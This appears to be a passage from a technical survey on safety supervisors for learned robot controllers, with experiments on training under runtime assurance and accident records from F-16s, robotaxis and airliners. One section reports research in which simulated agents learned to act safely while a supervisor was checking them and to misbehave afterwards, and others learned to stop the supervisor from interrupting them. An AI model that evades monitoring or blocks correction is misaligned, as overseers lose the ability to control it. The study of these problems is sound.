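*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a modular system that used no robot training data with π0.5-DROID, an end-to-end model trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. In the modular system, ready-made neural networks identify the objects and their shapes, a planner searches for a collision-free sequence of movements, and a conventional controller carries it out.

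| Type of scene | TiPToP | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| One simple move | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distracting objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction that needs interpreting, such as "largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All scenes | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP's lead over the end-to-end model was larger on its developers' own robot than at a second laboratory. On the developers' robot, TiPToP succeeded in 70% of trials and the end-to-end model in 22.5%. At the second laboratory, whose members also co-wrote the paper, TiPToP succeeded in 56% and the end-to-end model in 36%. The scenes also differed, so the smaller lead doesn't prove bias, but the second laboratory's results are a safer guide to what another laboratory would find.

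The end-to-end model did better on simple moves and whenever a grasp slipped, because it kept observing the scene and tried again. TiPToP observes the scene and plans only once, before it moves, so it carries on with an empty hand after a grasp slips. This is an old weakness of sense-plan-act, and it comes from this system's design rather than from modularity. Shen and colleagues suggest replanning after each step, or using end-to-end policies as skills under the planner.

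End-to-end training also wins when the test resembles the training data. On MolmoSpaces, a large simulated benchmark, TiPToP succeeded 46.1% of the time, more often than any end-to-end model that had not trained on data from the benchmark's simulators. The best model that had trained on such data reached 60.1%. Models without a planner now almost solve LIBERO, a benchmark that supplies demonstrations of the tasks it tests. On its long tasks, *S²-VLA* (2026) reports 96.4%, and *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model from 17.3% to 97.6%. The hierarchy that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch reached 74.2% on the same tasks a year earlier, so its 8-point gain from planning is weak evidence about today's best models.

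Planning still helps when demonstrations are few or conditions change. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit plan, with a pointer to the current step, to a model trained on few demonstrations. The model's success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on LIBERO, from 45.4% to 51.8% on a harder version held out from training, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot.

### Nobody measured predictability

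All these teams measured success, and some also measured progress, speed or energy use. None tested whether an observer could predict what the robot would do. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026) comes closest. It measures whether a robot follows the steps in the right order and how many procedural mistakes it makes.

Success rate is a poor measure of predictability. The end-to-end model failed the four-block puzzle every time, in much the same way, so anyone who had watched a few attempts could have predicted the next. It succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, which made the outcome of any single attempt harder to predict.

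TiPToP completes its plan before the arm moves, so an observer could read which objects it will pick up and in what order. But Shen and colleagues traced 55 failures to their causes and found that 31 were missed or unstable grasps, which a reader of the plan would not have foreseen. To test predictability directly, researchers could show people either the plan or recordings of earlier runs, ask them to forecast the next run, and score their forecasts for both kinds of robot.

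## Experiments on learned controllers trained under a safety supervisor

Brooks added a second layer to Allen without changing the modules in the first, but a module that is still learning changes in response to the layer above it. Suppose the delivery robot's travel module is a neural network, and a supervisor brakes the robot half a metre from any obstacle throughout training. The robot then never hits a trolley, even when the network drives it towards one at full speed, so the network gets no training signal to slow down by itself.

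The Simplex proof still holds because it covers any untrusted controller. But the network's learned behavior determines how often the supervisor has to act, whether the parcels arrive, and what happens if one of the proof's assumptions fails. On a wet floor, for example, a network that slows down on its own gives some extra protection, while one that relies on the supervisor to brake gives none. An agent is *dependent* on its supervisor if it can't both behave safely and do its job without the supervisor.

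### 880 agents, with the supervisor on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 small networks in simulation to find out when controllers become dependent on the supervisor. One task was to balance a pendulum, and the other two were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit is about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres and falls as it gets closer.

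The supervisors were Simplex switches and safety filters, each in two versions. An *explicit* supervisor uses a recoverable set that the designer wrote down in advance. An *implicit* one simulates the backup to check whether it could still recover. There were five training set-ups:

1. no supervisor
2. no supervisor, but a penalty for breaking a limit
3. a supervisor, with no penalty
4. a supervisor, with a penalty each time it intervenes
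5. a supervisor whose command replaces the network's own in the training data.

Hamilton and colleagues used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done, while SAC also reuses older experience. They trained each of the 88 combinations from 10 random starting points, called *seeds*, and tested every finished policy 100 times with the supervisor on and 100 times with it off.

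Hamilton and colleagues took this care because they distrusted earlier work. When they tried to replicate published comparisons, they found that some had given the supervised learners easier starting positions or tuned only the new method's settings. Others had let the unsupervised learners continue after a crash, so those learners also had to learn how to recover. Many used a single random seed. Once the researchers removed the inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

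The table gives their results for PPO on two-dimensional docking.

| Supervisor in training | Penalty | Docked, supervisor on | Docked, supervisor off | Steps over a limit per test, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit Simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit Simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit Simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit filter | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
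| Explicit filter | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit filter | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit filter | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Without a penalty, three of the four supervisors produced agents that docked well over 90% of the time under supervision but at most 34% of the time without it. The agents from the first row still docked without supervision, but they broke the speed limit in about two thirds of their steps, which a count of successful dockings would not show.

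Whether agents depended on the supervisor varied with the task and, under the same set-up, with the random seed. On the pendulum, PPO agents from the third and fourth set-ups scored the same with the supervisor on or off.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit Simplex is the best supervisor to train under, reasoning that it intervenes only at the last moment and so lets the learner explore more. This conclusion is less secure than the finding about dependence. Agents from the first set-up never trained with a supervisor, so the supervisor's type can't have affected them, yet the four batches of ten docked in 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% of unsupervised tests. Batches can therefore differ this much by chance. Such differences can't explain the drop from 96% to 19%, because both figures come from the same agents.

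The size of the penalty may also explain why explicit Simplex did well. Docking added 1 to the reward, each intervention subtracted 0.001, and each step over the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1. Agents trained under explicit Simplex without a penalty for interventions averaged about −22 with the supervisor on. Interventions alone can't produce such a low score, so this supervisor must have let the agents exceed the limit. In the set-up with the penalty, speeding therefore lowered the reward substantially even under supervision, and the agents learned not to speed. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

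Overall, the second set-up trained the best agents most consistently. Those agents can't have learned to rely on a supervisor, but they were free to break the limits while they learned, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the fourth set-up for training that has to be safe throughout. They also found that PPO gained more from a supervisor than SAC did, but SAC hardly ever learned to dock, partly because the rewards had been chosen for PPO.

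The implicit filter was a bad supervisor for three-dimensional docking, where it intervened at practically every step. PPO agents from the second set-up docked in 80% of tests run without the filter and 3% of tests run with it.

### Why some learners ignore a supervisor

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, lists the states, the actions, the chance of each next state and the rewards. It takes for granted that the action the agent chooses is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function

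P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor that first simulates how the agent would behave elsewhere. It can also represent a worn motor.

Whether a learner adapts to this function depends on what its algorithm calculates. *Q-learning* stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from carrying out action a in state s. The estimates settle when they satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

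Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over next states s′ of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The equation does not include the supervisor's function. The left side refers to an action the agent has actually carried out, and taking the maximum assumes that the agent can carry out whichever next action is best. The solution is therefore the best policy without a supervisor, even though the learner trained under one.

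Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork. The long corridor earns it 4 points. In the short corridor it earns 10 for driving fast, 6 for driving slowly and 0 for stopping, but a supervisor turns nine out of ten "fast" commands into stops. With γ = 1, three kinds of learner settle on three different policies:

- **Q-learning** credits each reward to the action that was carried out, so in the short corridor "fast" is worth 10. This beats 4, so the robot takes the short corridor and commands "fast". It earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 on average.
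- **Empirical Sarsa** replaces the maximum with the value of the next action actually carried out. The short corridor is then worth 1, so the robot takes the long one and earns 4. If it found itself in the short corridor, it would still command "fast".
- **Direct reward maximisation** tries whole policies and compares their totals. Short and fast earns 1, long earns 4, and short and slow earns 6, so the robot drives slowly down the short corridor.

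Sarsa also has a *virtual* form, which uses the next action that the policy would have chosen without the supervisor. It ignores the supervisor, as Q-learning does.

The designer can change the outcome by changing what the learner records. If the robot credited each reward to the command it sent, "fast" would have a value of 1, and the robot would learn through Q-learning to drive slowly. In Hamilton and colleagues' third and fourth set-ups, the training data recorded the network's own command even when the supervisor overrode it. Those agents therefore learned how to act with a supervisor present, and many came to depend on it.

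Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong established part of this in 2016, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one, and showed that these affect what ordinary Sarsa learns but not what Q-learning or a modified form of Sarsa learns. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to overrides that depend on the policy in any way. Their proof for Q-learning covers learners that keep a table of estimates and carry out every action in every state again and again. The robot at the fork meets this condition only because one "fast" command in ten gets through. If the supervisor blocked them all, the estimate for "fast" would stay at its initial value.

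Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in three tiny simulated worlds, using an evolutionary method as the algorithm that maximises reward directly. In the first world, a flaw in the reward paid agents for misbehaving, and a supervisor simulated each policy to catch this. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa misbehaved openly, and the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa chose a less valuable task that had no supervisor. The evolutionary method earned the most, with a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and misbehaved afterwards. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, although they earned the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

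In the second world, an agent could prevent its supervisor from interrupting it. The two algorithms that adapt to overrides learned to do so, and the two that ignore overrides did not. So a learner may come to avoid correction as well as to rely on it, a worry that also applies to language models that learn to seek reward. In the third world, the algorithms that ignore overrides did worse. The agent could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made many of its later actions random. These algorithms drank it because they also ignore damage to their own control.

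### Training on corrected commands

In Hamilton and colleagues' fifth set-up, recording the supervisor's command instead of the network's usually failed to teach safe behaviour. PPO agents trained this way almost never docked, and on the pendulum they lasted an average of 65 steps out of 200 without the supervisor. SAC agents, however, balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues compared this method of training on corrected commands with a penalty, using two other learning algorithms and their own pendulum. In the penalty version, the training data kept the network's unsafe command and gave it a large negative reward, and the backup then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, they tested each policy from the same 1,000 starting positions. In every test, the policies trained on corrected commands issued a command from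 which the backup could not have recovered, which ended the test after an average of about 15 of 500 steps. The policies trained with the penalty never issued such a command. Training with random safe commands in place of unsafe ones, instead of the backup's commands, also led to failure in all 1,000 tests.

A learner that records only safe commands has no evidence about what unsafe commands lead to, so its estimates for them are guesses. This happens with "fast" when the supervisor blocks every attempt. Penalizing blocked commands gives the learner that evidence without letting the machine crash.

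### Retraining after a takeover

In ordinary Simplex, the untrusted controller learns nothing when the backup takes over, so it may make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex uses the takeover as a lesson:

1. The network proposes an unrecoverable command, and the backup takes over as usual.
2. While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands. None of them reaches the motors, but a simulation predicts where each would have led one step later.
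3. Training penalises the proposals that would have been unrecoverable and scores the rest on performance.
4. The decision module returns control once the machine is well inside the safe region, or once a simulation predicts that the network will not cause another takeover soon.

The experiment used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining steps. The network was then tested alone from 1,000 starting positions.

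| Outcome of the test | Before retraining | After 20,000 steps | After 50,000 steps | After 71,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Issued an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

The 71,000 steps of retraining helped more than another three million steps of the original training. Retraining concentrates on the places where the network goes wrong, which general training seldom covers. But the obstacles were in the same positions in training and in the tests, so some of the improvement may come from the network having learned those positions. The rover also still needs its backup, since 8 failures in 1,000 is too many for a machine that makes thousands of trips.

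A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by pumping insulin. The backup switches the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin once it has been delivered. Before retraining, the network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, and after only 61 updates it did so in none. Phan and colleagues had deliberately under-trained this network, so the result shows that retraining can fix a bad controller. The rover test is better evidence that retraining can improve a controller that already works fairly well.

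### Keeping the same supervisor

A controller's dependence on its supervisor does harm only if the supervisor fails, changes or disappears. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a designer trains with an ideal filter and never removes it, the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy. An ideal filter changes a command only if the command might take the machine out of the largest control-invariant set of safe states. It therefore leaves every always-safe policy unchanged and available to the learner, and makes every other policy safe by correcting its commands.

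Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car, with five seeds. One filter simulated the backup until the car stopped and allowed no violations during training. Another relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

Adding a filter only after training works less well. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which simulated four-legged robots play a touchdown game. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In one version, both robots race for a line; in the second, one robot attacks and the other defends. The table compares the paper's method with four others, each tested with and without the filter.

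| Filter present | Race: games won | Race: games without a violation | Attack and defence: games won | Attack and defence: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37–56% | 65–84% | 22–68% | 47–70% |
| Only in the tests | 41–54% | 84–92% | 31–50% | 69–77% |
| In training and tests | 76.5% | 90% | 77.5% | 88% |

Adding the safety filter only after training made the robots safer but hardly changed how often they won the race. In the attack-and-defence task, it lowered the win rate of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies never learned to work with the filter, so they keep proposing commands that it blocks. On a real robot against a human opponent, their own method succeeded in 7 of 10 rounds in each role. The best of the other methods, which ran without the filter, succeeded in 5 as attacker and 6 as defender,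 but this difference is too small to mean much.

A supervisor can also help a policy learn. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to choose both a motor command and how long to hold it. Longer holds require less computing and communication, but the machine may drift into danger before the next command. When the supervisor predicted such a drift, it substituted a backup command with the shortest hold, and the network received a large penalty.

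Without the supervisor and its penalty, the average hold fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The cart and the drone also strayed much further from their targets. These averages come from three seeds, and the effects of the override and the penalty can't be separated because both were removed together. A second comparison suggests that the override mattered. When Haroon and colleagues replaced it with an adjustable penalty for the same predicted dangers, the holds were 21 to 52% shorter and the drone broke its hard limits in up to 35% of cases.

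PPO did badly under this supervisor. Its best average hold on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for an algorithm that reuses old experience. Haroon and colleagues think such algorithms learn more from rare, heavy penalties because they can replay them. Hamilton and colleagues found the reverse with a different reward, so neither result shows which algorithm generally works better under a supervisor.

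### From pendulums to walking robots

The evidence on dependence comes from very small problems. Two numbers describe the pendulum's state and six describe the spacecraft's, and the supervisors used the exact values. Hamilton and colleagues used networks with two layers of 64 units. They expect the trends that held across their three tasks to hold in more complex ones, but the pendulum and spacecraft results already differed on whether PPO agents become dependent. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs apply to agents that store their estimates in tables, and a neural network's estimates may not converge in the same way.

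Haroon and colleagues' result was weaker on their largest task, a drone with 12 state variables. Removing the supervisor roughly doubled the tilt errors but left the average hold almost unchanged, at about 0.31 seconds. The adjustable penalty did as well as the override on this task and caused no hard violations. The trained policy never triggered the supervisor in the tests, even when the drone's mass was 30% above or below the expected value. This was fortunate, because the proof that the backup steadies the machine does not apply to that drone at the shortest hold they used.

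Training through a filter works on much larger machines. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a humanoid with 29 joints to walk while keeping its whole body away from a protected region around a person. In simulation, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the score it earned without a filter. When a strong push made it impossible to both stay upright and avoid the person, the robot learned to fall away from them. But the filter is a neural network, and Zhang and colleagues describe its outputs as practical estimates, not a formal certificate. Wu and colleagues' filter is also learned, and their robots still broke a rule in about one game in ten.

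## Service records and accident investigations

Supervisors have also spent years in service on fighter jets, airliners and public roads, where no experimenter chooses the conditions. One of the best documented is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as a runtime assurance system in which an automatic monitor that engineers can inspect oversees a complex black box, the human pilot. This is in effect a Simplex architecture with a person in place of the neural network.

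### A supervisor that waits until the last second

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of the horizon or concentrated too long on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six successive warning systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the early ones so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

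Auto GCAS takes the controls instead:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, satellite positioning (GPS) and inertial navigation, which tracks the jet's own accelerations and rotations, locate the jet on the map.
3. The system scans the map ahead and builds a profile of the highest points.
4. It continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
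5. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). It returns control once the jet is clear.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trigger in step 5. The method resembles that of the implicit supervisors in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, which simulate the backup to check whether it could still recover.

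The timing came from test flights in which pilots dived at the ground from many angles. Burns's team found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so it set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. That is too late for most pilots to save themselves but early enough for a computer. At 550 knots in a 45-degree dive, a jet loses about 650 feet of height per second, so it would drop about 160 to 530 feet in the remaining reaction time.

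Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. Pilots had switched off earlier systems that bothered them, and a system that is off cannot prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives detailed rules for the first two requirements. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem the recovery depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery and to turn the system off.

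That last freedom can make the aircraft lose more height. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the test engineer Mark Skoog as saying that in an earlier version, which pilots could always override, a 0.3-second override used up hundreds of extra feet. In the dive above, the aircraft descends about 200 feet during a 0.3-second delay, not counting any height lost if the pilot steers the wrong way.

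### Saves, and crashes it did not prevent

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If those tests were representative, they rule out a failure rate above about 0.2% at 95% confidence. The Air Force began fitting the system to newer F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system rolled the jet upright, and the student woke and helped to pull it up.

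That was the fourth save. After a save in July 2020, AFRL put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and later at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In 2016 the Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s.

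Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot is unconscious and the jet is diving, and harder when a conscious pilot was already starting to pull up. The count also leaves out crashes and unnecessary recoveries. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions, but this figure applies only when the system is installed, switched on and working. Three crashes show how those conditions can fail.

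In April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team blacked out while rejoining the formation and died in the crash. Metzler (2020), who was the medical member of the investigation board, writes that an automatic pull-up system would probably have prevented the death. The squadron was not using it because an unwanted pull-up in close formation could cause a collision. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot stopped steering about 3,500 feet above the ground, and recovery became impossible below 2,300 feet. The jet descended from the first height to the second in about two seconds, and the pilot began to pull up roughly three seconds later.

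The second crash, in Michigan in December 2020, involved an older F-16 without Auto GCAS. The pilot became disoriented at night in cloud while trying to restart the navigation system. The jet's ground warning relied on a radar altimeter in its belly, which couldn't track the ground at the jet's steep angles. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) concludes that the pilot would have received no cue from it. When the jet was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, an immediate 7 g pull would have needed only about 2,000 feet. But even if Auto GCAS had been fitted, it might have been unavailable, because the jet's GPS was tracking no satellites and its inertial navigation was off or realigning.

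The third crash shows that this can happen. In May 2023, an F-16 that did have the system lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in South Korea. The fault disabled both inertial navigation and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024). The pilot was in cloud with two horizon displays that disagreed, and could not find the horizon. By the time the jet dropped below the cloud, it was too low and diving too steeply to recover, so the pilot ejected at 710 feet and survived. The fault that disoriented the pilot had also disabled the protection against disorientation. If pilots lost the horizon on one flight in 10,000 and the supervisor were independently unavailable on one in 1,000, both would happen on one flight in 10 million. But when a single electrical fault causes both, they coincide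 as often as that fault occurs. A second F-16 crashed in South Korea that December after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

The Thunderbirds' worry about formations is a feature interaction that AFRL has worked on. The ground system could pull a jet up into its neighbour. A second supervisor, for collisions between aircraft, chooses among nine manoeuvres, one of which pushes the nose down and could send the jet into a hill. AFRL had built and flight-tested a version combining the two systems by 2017, but later explained that it was not in service because the jets lacked a suitable data link for exchanging positions.

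### Layers in a driverless car

Driverless cars have a learned planner where the F-16 has a pilot. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a large learned model that proposes trajectories and an onboard layer that validates them. The model also produces some of the signals used for validation, so the layer is not fully independent of it. The *Waymo Safety Report* (2021) describes further backups. A second computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, and a separate collision-avoidance system monitors the road immediately ahead and behind, and brakes if the main system doesn't. When a car can't continue its trip, it performs a fallback manoeuvre that ends in what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop.

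Nvidia's 2026 announcement of its driving software for a Mercedes-Benz car describes a similar division. A network trained end to end does most of the driving, and a conventional program runs beside it as a safety layer. The system still needs an attentive driver.

The most explicit published check comes from the company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua define the smallest safe gap behind another car as

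d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b the braking it is certain to apply. The car in front travels at v_f and brakes at no more than B. With the delivery robot's numbers and a stationary obstacle, the formula gives the same 4.25 metres as before.

For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is about 40 metres. The last term subtracts 25 metres because the car in front also needs room to stop. If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, the car behind needs about 65 metres and has only 40. The designer has to decide whether to include that case in the model. If it is included, the car behind must leave gaps that other drivers will keep moving into.

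### 270 million miles and a closed freeway

Waymo compared its cars' record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers. It found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

The company ran this comparison itself, and each choice about which human drivers, roads and crashes to include can favour one side. For example, police records miss unreported crashes, so analysts add an estimate of them to the human total. If that estimate raised the human rate by half and were entirely wrong, the reduction would fall from 82% to 73%. The human rate would have to be too high by a factor of about 5.6 (1/0.18) to remove the difference. An error that large seems unlikely, so the result is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people on the roads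 where they drive.

Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles would produce about three at the national rate. Chance could easily double or halve a number that small. The record also covers the whole service, including the sensors, the learned planner, the safety layer, the remote staff and the choice of streets, so it doesn't show how many crashes the safety layer prevented. To find out, Waymo would have to count the commands that the layer rejected and work out, probably in simulation, what each would have led to.

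An injury rate also leaves out failures that hurt nobody. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. For the second time that year, it suspended driverless freeway rides across the country, but it kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

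A check that covers only collisions would let a car enter an empty closed lane, and would treat a patrol car as something to steer around. If the cars' final safety check works this way, it met its specification, much as the ordinary supervisor in Tsai and Hariri's experiment did when it let cars fail their missions. Stopping, the usual fallback, is also less attractive on a freeway. A car that stops because it can't interpret a closure becomes an obstacle in fast traffic, and one that stops inside the closure may block the workers.

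### Two aircraft that pushed their own noses down

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Many airliners therefore have a backup function that pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too large, which is sensible only if the measurement is right.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which worked when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. It moved the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots corrected it with switches on the control column. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS began again. This happened more than 20 times before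 the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In its final report on the flight, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) criticises the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about the crew. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement quickly and, if it continued, to cut the power to the tail's motor. But the manuals did not describe MCAS, and the false readings also set off several other warnings at once. The day before, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault had cut the power and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The backup could therefore work, but it depended on people working out under pressure what was wrong.

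The function was more powerful than its limit of 2.5 degrees suggested, because each correction by the pilots reset it and allowed another full movement. A second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157 people after another false reading. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column.

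Comparing sensors does not always keep out false data. The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, but on Qantas flight 72, in October 2008, the flight computers still accepted false values. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) explains how this happened. One of three units that process air and motion data began sending brief, false spikes. The flight computers compared all three values, and when one strayed from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the current value again. A single spike therefore did no harm, but the computers accepted a second spike if it came 1.2 seconds after the first.

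The aircraft had been cruising normally, but the computers reacted as if it were about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply, twice within three minutes. People and loose objects hit the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured. The filter's designers had considered spikes, but not spikes with this spacing. Testing one spike at a time would never have found the fault, just as testing Branicky's two modules separately would never reveal that the system diverges when it switches between them.

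### A second's delay in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) describes the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, its software switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

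The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking, so they had added a one-second delay in which the software suppressed hard braking while it checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained, too little time to avoid the collision, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 miles per hour.

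A rough calculation shows what the second was worth. At the start of the delay, the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour (19 m/s) and was about 22 metres away. The software's braking limit was 7 m/s². Full braking from that moment would have cut the speed at impact to about

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or 17 miles per hour. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since brakes take time to build up force. The collision would still have happened, but at a speed that pedestrians usually survive.

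The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with the braking system on. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Although Volvo ran the simulations itself, they suggest that Uber had disabled a layer that would have worked. The remaining backup was the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors.

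Uber's delay and the F-16's second requirement were both meant to limit needless interventions. Auto GCAS waits only until the last moment when its backup would still work, but Uber's delay lasted a full second, no matter how little time was left.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

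Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering company Exponent to investigate. They reported in January 2024 that the car had lost track of the pedestrian and misidentified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a minor side impact. It finally stopped because it detected a fault with one of its wheels, not a person. In its recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

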